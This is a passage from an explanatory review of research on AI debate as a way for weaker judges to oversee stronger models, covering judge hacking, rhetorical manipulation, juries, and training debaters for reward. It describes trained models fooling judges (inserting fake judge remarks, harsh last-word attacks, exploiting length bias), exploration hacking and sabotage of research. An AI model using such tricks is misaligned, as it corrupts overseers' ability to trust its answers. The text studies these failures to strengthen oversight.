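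Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not far more. This fits the Google DeepMind results and the losses of the small open models. The results for human judges are harder to explain this way, since the gap in ability between them and the debaters was presumably the largest and they still improved. Carro and colleagues did not deliberately vary this gap, and people differ from small models in more than ability. For example, a person who knows little about supersonic aircraft may still be good at noticing an evasive reply.

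Some of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing debate with different baselines. Debate may beat either kind of consultant and still leave the judge no better off than with the answer alone, as the gpt-oss mathematics results show. An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same judges the same questions with and without a source to quote, and comparing debate with both kinds of consultant and with the answer alone. Nobody has yet done this with both human and model judges.

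### One critique or a full debate?

A person who only wants to check an answer may not need a full debate. They can ask a second model for one critique and give it to the judge with the answer. Full debate added two more rounds of speeches from both sides. In the table of macro-F1 scores, the single critique did better than full debate in four rows and worse in the other four. The difference was at most about 2 points, except in one mathematics row where the single critique was 5 points ahead.

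Adding a second defender does not replace a critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own solution to a programming problem. With the larger Qwen models, the judge did not improve significantly, and with Qwen3-4B it became worse.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) adds evidence about better critiques and about rebuttals. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. They then favoured the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest and checked whether these were correct. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing any model's weights. The study measures the quality of the selected answers, whereas Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the verdicts.

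On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's rating alone made the chosen solutions more convincing but less often correct. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect. Choosing the critiques that lowered a solution's rating most made no detectable difference compared with using unselected critiques. The main tests used only 28 questions in three subjects, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

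Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. This seems to conflict with the finding that rebuttals do not change verdicts. One possible reason is that the Arcadia researchers turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. The critics in their debates often announced several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious and gave the proposer false objections to answer. The critics that Elasky and colleagues used rarely invented objections, so a rebuttal had little to correct.

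A single critique is therefore the better choice when the critic is honest, makes few false accusations and can find flaws that the judge would miss. The case for letting the proposer reply is strongest when the critic might be wrong or trying to mislead. The experiments with honest critics give little evidence of how well a reply would work against a dishonest one.

Elasky and colleagues recommend a trial before relying on either method. The person takes a small sample of answers already known to be right or wrong and has the critic and the judge classify them separately. If the critic does no better than the judge, extra rounds are unlikely to help. If the critic does better, the person can run some short debates and read the judge's reasons to see whether the judge tested the critic's objections or only repeated them.

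## How can a debater win with a wrong answer?

A critic that is trying to be right may mislead a judge by accident, but a debater that is trying to win may do it deliberately, by working out which mistakes the judge tends to make and building its case around them. Researchers call this judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues describe a hacked judge as one "fooled into incorrectly giving high reward." An obfuscated argument wins because nobody can find its flaw, but a hacked judge may accept a flaw that is in plain view.

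Suppose the human judge in the debate about counting primes thinks 91 is prime, as many people do, although it is 7 × 13. Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, one too many, and splits her counts so that the extra prime is 91. Bob disputes the false half in every round until only 91 is left. The judge then sides with Alice, despite being right about the other 99 numbers.

Bob can exploit the judge's errors too. In the earlier example of the million-step calculation, he attacks a correct step that the judge gets wrong.

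### Random errors and shared errors

Judges also make random mistakes, for example because they are tired or misread a sentence. A majority vote among several judges reduces these mistakes, just as repeating a debate does.

A debater can win with a wrong answer by finding a question on which a common intuition misleads most people, such as the feeling that a coin is due to land tails after five heads. Adding judges then makes the problem worse, because a larger vote more accurately reflects what people tend to think. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time.

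*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Even inattention can be systematic. If judges tend to skim the middle of a long speech, a debater can put the weakest step of the argument there.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, June 2026) argues that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. It also argues that judges need to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, not just on average.

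Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that if judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate in practice, but they did not know whether people are good enough judges.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

The false belief about 91 helps only a debater who needs 91 to be prime. Other weaknesses, such as being impressed by technical language, can help either side. Liu and colleagues tested four of these weaknesses in October 2026.

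The debates used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each side made three speeches, in which it set out the facts, argued for its suspect's guilt and replied to the other side. Neither side could invent evidence.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues then made more debates by rewriting one side's arguments to use one of four manipulations. They wrote two versions of each manipulation for the side that was right and two for the side that was wrong, which gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates in total. After exclusions, there were 369 participants, who each judged one debate and were offered a bonus for identifying the culprit.

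On average, using a manipulation raised a side's win rate by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% if it used a manipulation and about 41% if its opponent did. The table shows the estimate for each manipulation.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length, with an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
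| Anchoring | Arranged its case so that early information would dominate | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used technical-sounding terms that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

All four intervals include zero, so the experiment does not show that any one manipulation works by itself. It also gave no evidence that some work better than others. The estimate for verbosity is hard to interpret because the longer case included an extra reason, which may have persuaded some judges on its merits.

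Liu and colleagues also had six language models judge every debate. They used a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote those that failed this test. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. But a debater determined to win could also test arguments on model judges and keep whatever worked, so the selection makes the experiment a reasonable imitation of judge hacking.

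Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But the accuser spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the culprits in the first two stories may simply have been easier to identify.

### Can the opponent expose the trick?

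Defenders of debate can reply that exposing tricks is the opponent's job. Bob can answer Alice's claim about 91 by saying "7 × 13". The judge can do the multiplication, which corrects the false belief. An error like this helps Alice only if Bob doesn't notice it, can't explain it or can't persuade the judge to give it up.

The detective experiment did not test this reply. Liu and colleagues manipulated one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the plain version and never pointed out the jargon or the fallacy. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of an unanswered trick, although Liu and colleagues say the influence of rhetoric persists when the other side can respond.

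Some judges noticed the manipulation without help. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This suggests that naming a trick could help. However, the judges answered the question about bias after their verdicts, and those who had rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

Michael and colleagues examined why judges in their human debates reached wrong verdicts. In 38% of these cases, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge ended the debate after one round. Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in only 8%. A debate could fall into several categories, and the percentages suggest a sample of only about two dozen. They also leave out debates in which an honest debater exposed a trick and won. Still,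 they show that an honest debater can lose because the judge misses the right reply or ends the debate before hearing it.

Pointing out a trick works best when the judge can confirm the accusation directly. In training runs without an opponent, the solver that Kenton and colleagues studied learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced", which a critic can expose just by quoting them. An accusation of jargon is harder to assess, because a dishonest debater can make it against an honest one who needs a technical term. The judge then has to know the subject well enough to tell whether the term adds anything.

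The opponent may also not notice the trick. A comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors. If Bob also thinks that 91 is prime, he won't dispute it.

### Does the honest side gain as much from rhetoric?

An honest debater can use rhetoric too. Suppose the right answer wins 60% of debates without manipulation. If only the dishonest debater uses a manipulation that lowers this rate by 8.6 percentage points, the right answer wins about 51%. If both debaters use manipulation and the effects cancel out, it still wins 60%.

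Nobody knows whether manipulations by both sides would cancel out. The estimate of 8.6 points combines manipulations that supported the right suspect with ones that supported the wrong suspect, and in none of the 68 debates did both sides use one. Some tricks are also worse for an honest debater to use. It can speak at length without saying anything false, but using a fallacy means defending a true answer with a bad argument.

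The experiments by Khan and colleagues are more encouraging, since judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Persuasive skill must have helped the honest side more in those debates, but part of that skill was probably finding good quotations, which debaters cannot do without a source text.

A judge's false intuition about the subject is more dangerous than a weakness for long speeches, because it supports only one answer. If no reply would change the judge's mind, two AIs competing for a reward will both give that answer, as with "lightning" in the power-cut example, and neither will point out that it is wrong.

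### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Voudouris and his co-authors suggested that diverse juries could reduce the risk. A debater facing a jury needs a claim that fools most of its members. Suppose each judge is wrong about 10% of claims and their errors are independent. The table shows how likely a debater is to find a claim that most judges get wrong, depending on how many claims it can choose from.

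| | 1 claim | 20 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Three judges | 2.8% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Seven judges | 0.3% | 5% | 93% |

Seven independent judges almost never misjudge a random claim, but a debater with a thousand claims to choose from will probably find one that fools them. If all the judges have the same blind spots, the extra judges make no difference.

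AI models on a judging panel tend to share blind spots rather than err independently. A panel of nine models may amount to only about two independent votes, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time and the best single model 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent when all the judges had the same prompt.

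Carro and colleagues' results with panels of judges only partly fit the theory. Discussion helped panels of different models but not panels of copies of one model, and confidence-weighted voting worked best for panels of people. But the debaters argued for assigned claims and did not know the judges' beliefs, so no panel faced a debater that was searching for its blind spots, which is the case that worried Voudouris and colleagues.

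A jury can also help detect questions that people judge badly. Irving and colleagues proposed using majority votes for this, since it may be enough to know which verdicts to distrust. Disagreement among jurors will reveal many random errors, but not errors that all the jurors share, such as the belief that 91 is prime.

### Narrower questions and written criteria

The person running the debate can narrow the question so that fewer tricks are relevant. Elasky and colleagues told participants in their programming debates to consider only whether a program gives the right output. Debaters could not argue about its speed or memory use, and the proposer was not to lose for how it handled details that the problem left open. A critic therefore could not win by raising doubts about efficiency that the judge could not assess. Narrowing does not correct a false belief about the question that remains,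 and such a belief is possible even about a question as narrow as "is 91 prime?"

Written criteria can make judges more careful. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess each side's evidence, logic and replies before deciding, and report that similar procedures have reduced variation between judges in court. In their experiment, judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for other judges who gave explanations. A checklist might direct more judges to such evidence. But the judges who focused on it may already have been more careful readers, and physical evidence may be less useful outside detective stories.

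Judges who apply the same criteria can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a model called Jev, grading from written criteria, was confidently wrong according to the answer key. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. The answer key may be at fault in some of these cases, but where it is right, the three extra judges corrected almost none of Jev's errors.

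### Checking single steps at random

Alice wins with 91 because she can choose where to put her error. If the judge randomly picks which steps to check, no debater can steer the judge to a particular one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies this idea to a person reviewing a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule must meet 1,000 requirements and breaks 50 of them. One random check finds a problem 5% of the time, and 60 checks find at least one 95% of the time.

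The person's mistakes add up, as in sensitivity-based debate. If they misjudge 1% of the checks, a perfect schedule passes all 60 only 55% of the time. The method also works only for claims that come with a list of simple requirements, and random checks will usually miss a single fault, as with obfuscated arguments.

An argument is harder to check in pieces than a schedule is. The same paper describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A judge who sees only one step can also miss that a word has changed meaning between steps. Cross-examination addresses this problem, but UK AISI notes that later experiments with people have not used it. It is difficult to test with human debaters because nobody can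 return a person to an earlier state of mind.

### Rules that allow for the judge's mistakes

UK AISI still lists avoiding systematic human error as an open problem for debate. In the 2025 post on dodging such errors, Irving proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say 1%. Bob would overrule the judge on 91, so Alice's false total would fail. With perfect play, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. A claim that most of 99 papers support a method could survive if 66 do, but a correct count of primes would fail because Bob could change the total by overruling the judge on a single number.

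Bob has to choose before the debate which questions to overrule, without writing out an enormous list. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it about each question as it comes up. The judge can put randomly drawn questions to the same copy to make sure it does not overrule too many.

It is hard to decide which set of questions the 1% should be a share of. If it is a share of the questions people normally face, Bob could overrule every question about the safety of one bridge, since these make up far less than 1%, and Alice could never show that a safe bridge is safe. The limit could instead apply to the questions that come up in debates. But skilled debaters may steer towards strange questions, and people who are right about 99% of everyday questions may do much worse on those. One reply to the post suggests estimating the error rate by giving questions to larger,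 more expert teams with more time. That would reveal mistakes the experts can correct, but not ones they share with the judge.

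## Does rewarding an AI for winning improve its answers?

When a model is trained through debate, it tries many answers, and each verdict makes it more likely to give answers like the winning one. This should improve the model's answers as long as right answers win more often than wrong ones. But the model may also learn to use anything else that sways the judge.

### Early attempts

The researchers who repeated the handwritten-digit experiment in 2019 also trained a neural network to recognise digits without the correct labels. The network received a whole image and guessed a digit. A debater then defended that guess before a judge who saw only six pixels, against an opponent that could change its claim. If the guess won, the researchers adjusted the network to make that guess more likely for that image.

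The trained network was right considerably more often than an honest debater won these debates. The researchers thought this was probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out. Suppose that "7" wins 60% of its debates about images of a 7, and every other guess wins 20%. A single verdict is unreliable, but over thousands of similar images the network learns that "7" wins most often. Errors don't cancel out if the judge consistently mistakes one digit for another. The debaters were also hardly better than ones that reveal pixels at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about skilled debate.

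In 2023, Anthropic rewarded versions of its Claude 2 model for winning debates about texts that the judge could not see. The debaters became better at winning, but this did not clearly make the judge more accurate. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when Anthropic also trained the judge on questions with known answers.

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a clearer gain on the same kind of question. At each of the model's turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. They trained the model, a small version of Llama 3, to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but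 training them did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the text, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success carried over to a second judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, which suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge. Rebuttal seemed to matter little, because the judge was as accurate after one speech per side as after two.

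In both experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so the reward could improve the model's arguments but not its choice of answer.

### Rewarding solutions to mathematics problems

In the experiment they published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answers. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and the votes of a weaker, unchanging judge divided the reward between them. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the competition-style mathematics problems alone. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

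For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in two other ways. In one, the judge voted without reading a critique. In the other, the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit for training with a judge. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
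|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Known answers gave a peak 4.7 points higher than the judge alone, and debate gave one 2.1 points higher:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap. This figure is less precise than it looks because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without a critic. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

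### Why the stable judge matters more than the peak

Without a critic, the model's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but then stayed near its peak.

The researchers could find each peak only because they had the correct answers. Someone who needs a judge does not have those answers, so they can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, they would probably train for too long, and the model would still seem to be improving as the reward rose. Debate's practical advantage over the judge alone is therefore probably larger than 2.1 points.

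To see how well the judge's votes tracked the truth, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*))

Here *a* is the number of right solutions accepted, *b* the number of wrong ones accepted, *c* the number of right ones rejected and *d* the number of wrong ones rejected. The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a model learns to fool its judge. In both columns, 70 of 100 solutions are right.

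| | Before judge hacking | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The reward rises although the solutions are no better. The model also has less reason to improve them, because the gap between the acceptance rates of right and wrong solutions narrows from 60 percentage points (90% against 30%) to 17 (97% against 80%).

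In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. The model trained without a critic learned to insert remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The model trained with a critic did not learn these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand which tricks debate prevents, or why.

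Tricks like this seem to spread easily from one problem to another. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model hacked the judge sooner. Its methods for pleasing the judge also carried over to new problems better than the mathematics it learned, probably because it can exploit a weakness in the judge on any problem, while a mathematical method works only on some. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach the model a trick that it uses on all of them.

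### Why critiques needed a word limit

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. The accuracy of the solutions then collapsed. When the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions get the same reward, so the proposer can't learn from it.

Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The solutions reached similar accuracy under all three limits. At 150 words, though, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language, and it sometimes dominated the debate. The researchers think training through debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

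Instructing the critic to be honest had little lasting effect. In most runs, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding meant losing the reward. Critics told to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is acceptable because, once training is over, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Unfair attacks are useful if the proposer learns to write correct solutions that withstand them. The word limit is harder to defend, because it can exclude a careful explanation of a subtle error as well as bluster.

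Another test suggests that the critic's main difficulty is persuading the judge. The researchers trained a critic on solutions from a fixed model, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell whether each solution was right when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's votes may have been too erratic to learn from, or the judge may have been too reluctant to change its verdict.

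### A weaker judge and one more speech

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. The judge could rarely solve a problem by itself, so it had to rely on the debate.

Without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critique slowed the judge's decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. Training with both the critique and the reply produced solutions nearly as accurate as those from training with the stronger judge and a critique alone. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

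The speeches were poor. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the proposer replied in capital letters with accusations of its own. Still, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it could read the reply. Kenton and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that further rounds help.

### Models instructed to give wrong answers

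The reward might fail if a model starts out trying to mislead. To test this, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to give wrong final answers. At first it did so, giving answers that its own working did not support and not explaining how it reached them. Sometimes it mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong.

During training, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with normal instructions, both with and without a critic. Debate kept its advantage in peak accuracy and in the stability of the judge. In a further test with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to mislead. It invented errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them, but the proposer's solutions improved almost as much as before.

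The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer, so the reward for winning favored ignoring the instruction. A harmful habit from earlier training could be harder to remove than the effect of a sentence in a prompt.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Using a fixed critic would take less compute, and the critic could not learn to hack the judge. A fixed critic was enough in Arcadia Alignment's imitation of training, since selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference. But in early runs by Kenton and colleagues, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one.

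The amount of training may explain the difference. The Arcadia researchers selected the best of at most 20 solutions, while a model trained over many steps has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. They suggest that a stronger critic may help only once the proposer has started to exploit the ordinary one. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helps only if the critic stays ahead of the judge, which a critic that learns can do.

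Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic, but neither was an adequate substitute for one. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem. The model hacked this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the second, the model had to divide its solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply, perhaps because the format interfered with the model's reasoning.

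### An experiment in which the critic hacked the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another experiment from 2026, in which researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate problems from MATH, an easier collection, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solutions improved, and their final accuracy was higher than after training without a critic but lower than after training with known answers.

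But the judge became less reliable, because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In debates where it spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The researchers who ran that experiment blamed the rules. Their critic gained from every rejection, even of a correct solution, and always spoke last. But the critic in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues had the same incentive and also spoke last, so these rules alone cannot explain why the judge there remained stable.

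Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a little over 500 words. When most solutions are right, a critic rarely has a real error to report. A critic that makes only valid objections can win at most 5 debates in 100 if 95% of solutions are right, compared with at most 27 if 73% are right. Easy problems therefore give the critic more reason to learn how to win without a valid objection.

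Two other differences probably mattered. Critiques in the other experiment could be several times longer than the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and the critic Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit had hacked the judge. The other experiment also had a weaker judge, and the same problem developed more slowly when that team used Qwen itself as the judge. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. In both experiments, the critic learned to exploit the judge when the rules left room for it. However, the accuracy of the solutions collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, while it kept rising in the other team's experiment.

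Solutions can improve under a bad judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose harsh critiques lead the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Right solutions then win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, so the model still learns to produce right ones. Progress stops only when the critic wins so often that this difference disappears. The other team trained with each method only once and warned against relying too heavily on its results.

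### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Lechner and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how debaters' learning can go wrong when it depends only on verdicts. In each round, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question and argues with an opponent.

In one example from Lechner and colleagues, the right answer to every question except one is "no", and the debaters know this. The proposer can defend "no" with either of two arguments. One always wins, and the other loses if the opponent gives the right reply. Earlier rounds don't show which is which, so even a perfect proposer may lose half its debates. The researchers prove that opposed debaters can then give wrong answers in half the rounds, even if each keeps its avoidable losses as low as possible. Debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake, on the exceptional question.

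The example shows that a proposer rewarded for winning can do well while giving wrong answers, but it doesn't have to give them. A proposer that answered "no" to all the ordinary questions and chose its argument at random would also lose at most half its debates on average, and it would almost never be wrong.

The number of wrong answers also depends on which losses the critic tries to minimize. Suppose it tries to minimize all its losses in the worst case. In the worst case, the proposer always has an argument that nobody can answer, so the critic loses every debate whatever it does, and never objecting is as good as any other strategy. In an example that Lechner and colleagues construct, a critic that never objects can let the same wrong answer stand forever, and 1,000 debates produce at least 250 wrong answers on average. If the critic minimizes only the losses it could have avoided, the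 average is at most 1.5.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look more closely at training AIs that cooperate. But the cooperating debaters in their model already want to give right answers, which is what training is supposed to achieve. The case for a zero-sum reward is that it does not depend on debaters already wanting to give right answers.

Mistaken verdicts make learning harder still, because the debaters can't tell whether they lost because they argued badly or because the judge made a mistake. In another example, the same answer is right for every question, but on each question one of the four possible exchanges leads to the wrong verdict even when the judge works as intended. Cooperating debaters can still learn the answer with fewer than 9 mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If the judge also misjudges 100 debates on average, the debaters can make at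 least 150 mistakes on average, whatever strategy they use.

If cooperating debaters can learn a problem from a perfect judge with at most *d* mistakes, they can keep their average number of mistakes to at most 16 × *d* × *k* when the judge gets *k* debates wrong. For example, when *d* is 2 and *k* is 10, the limit is 320 mistakes.

The researchers designed these worst-case examples to make learning difficult. In the mathematics experiment, the solutions improved even though the judge made mistakes throughout training. But the theory shows that training with a judge who is wrong in 1% of debates will not necessarily produce a model that is wrong about 1% of the time.

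### What else has to be true

In 2025, UK AISI sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The sketch covers what a developer would still have to show before relying on a model trained until it wins debates, even if the debate rules are good and the judge has no serious systematic errors.

In the sketch, an AI company has the model do research in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours and send back something like a scientific paper. The main risk is that the model sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument that it will not do so depends on four conditions, and UK AISI does not think current techniques can establish them all.

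**The model explores fully.** Training can reward only what a model tries. A model might avoid trying a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a critic that never mentions a certain kind of flaw will never be rewarded for finding one. One proposed check is to sample many answers from a model the developer trusts and see whether the best of them would earn much more reward than the model's own answers. But there is no reliable way yet to rule out exploration hacking. Experiments by Brown, Kirch and colleagues suggest that weaker judges and longer debates can make training slower to remove deliberate underperformance.

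**Training converges.** The debaters need to end up close to the best strategies, where neither could gain much by changing. To check this, Kenton and colleagues held debates between earlier and later versions of their model. The proposer kept improving until training was about 40% complete, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. But training can settle before it reaches the best strategies. Accuracy levelled off 2.6 points below the peak for known answers, and the researchers cannot explain why.

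Some rules may also be too hard to learn. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, the game intended to prevent obfuscated arguments. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that a model may be unable to learn to follow incentives that are good in theory.

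Their experiment is weak evidence against the game itself. The main model had only a billion parameters, and the researchers updated the prover about 20 times in 100 rounds of training. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, so the experiment could not show whether the incentives work.

**Honesty lasts in use.** A model may behave differently once it meets new kinds of questions or can tell that training is over. The sketch's solution is to continue training, with debates still testing the model's answers and actions while it works and the developer regularly retraining it on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues plan to use only the proposer's first answer after training, which takes much less computation but would not reveal such a change. They suggest that a developer worried about this could sometimes hold the full debate.

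**Occasional errors are tolerable.** Training through debate can at best make errors rare. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions during a task and 1% of them are bad. As a worst case, UK AISI assumes the model chooses those ten to do as much damage as possible. The task is then safe only if sabotage would take clearly more than ten bad actions.

The sketch includes two measures to make sabotage harder. The company resets the data centre after each task so the model cannot build on earlier bad actions. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Neither measure is enough if a single bad action could cause a disaster, because even a very low error rate allows such an action.

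## Are answers that win debates useful as well as correct?

Most experiments on debate measure whether answers are correct. Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic problems because they could compare each verdict with a known answer. But someone asking for advice also needs an answer that is informative and helps them do what they want.

Suppose the town that had the power cut asks two AIs how to prevent another one. An answer is correct if it is true, and informative if it rules out many other possibilities. An answer is easy to check if the judge can confirm it with little work, and good for the town's purpose if acting on it would prevent power cuts at a reasonable cost. The table uses invented facts to show that an answer can have some of these properties without the others.

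| Answer | Correct | Informative | Easy to check | Good for the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Look after the equipment better." | Yes | No | Yes | Little help |
| "The transformer that failed was 50 years old." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little help |
| "Replace the three oldest transformers, which will prevent 60% of power cuts." | Almost (the true figure is 55%) | Yes | Yes | Good |
| "Change the settings on 40 switches, which will prevent 90% of power cuts." | Yes | Yes | No | Best |

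The new switch settings would let neighbouring power lines share the load when a transformer fails, but showing that this works takes a long simulation.

### How the question affects which answer wins

A judge who decides only whether an answer is correct will pass "look after the equipment better" but might fail the plan to replace transformers because its figure is five points too high. A judge who decides which answer is more useful will choose the plan. Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to reward the most useful true statement. This covers both correctness and usefulness, so the judge has to decide how much a small error matters. They expected the behaviour of strong but imperfect debaters to depend heavily on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

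How useful the winning answer is also depends on which answers are permitted. If the town asks "should we replace the three oldest transformers, yes or no?", the AIs can't give vague answers, but they also can't propose changing the switches.

With no restrictions, a debater might win without answering the question. In an example from *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4, and Bob describes a practical way to reduce a threat to humanity. The judge is told to choose the better answer to the question, but a judge who cares most about consequences might choose Bob. The post predicts that as debaters become more capable, they will first clarify and extend the questions people ask and eventually ignore them.

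One reader objected that the judge could use Bob's information and still give the win to Alice. The post argues that the judge may want to train the AIs to provide more information like Bob's. This reason is weaker when debate is an incentive for a single question, because the verdict then doesn't train anything. The post also considers restricting debaters to a fixed list of answers, which seems to remove the problem in practice. But this could be slow or even unsafe, for example if the only safe reply is that the question rests on a mistake, so the post treats it as a possible fallback if nothing else is safe.

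### When a rival answer discourages vagueness

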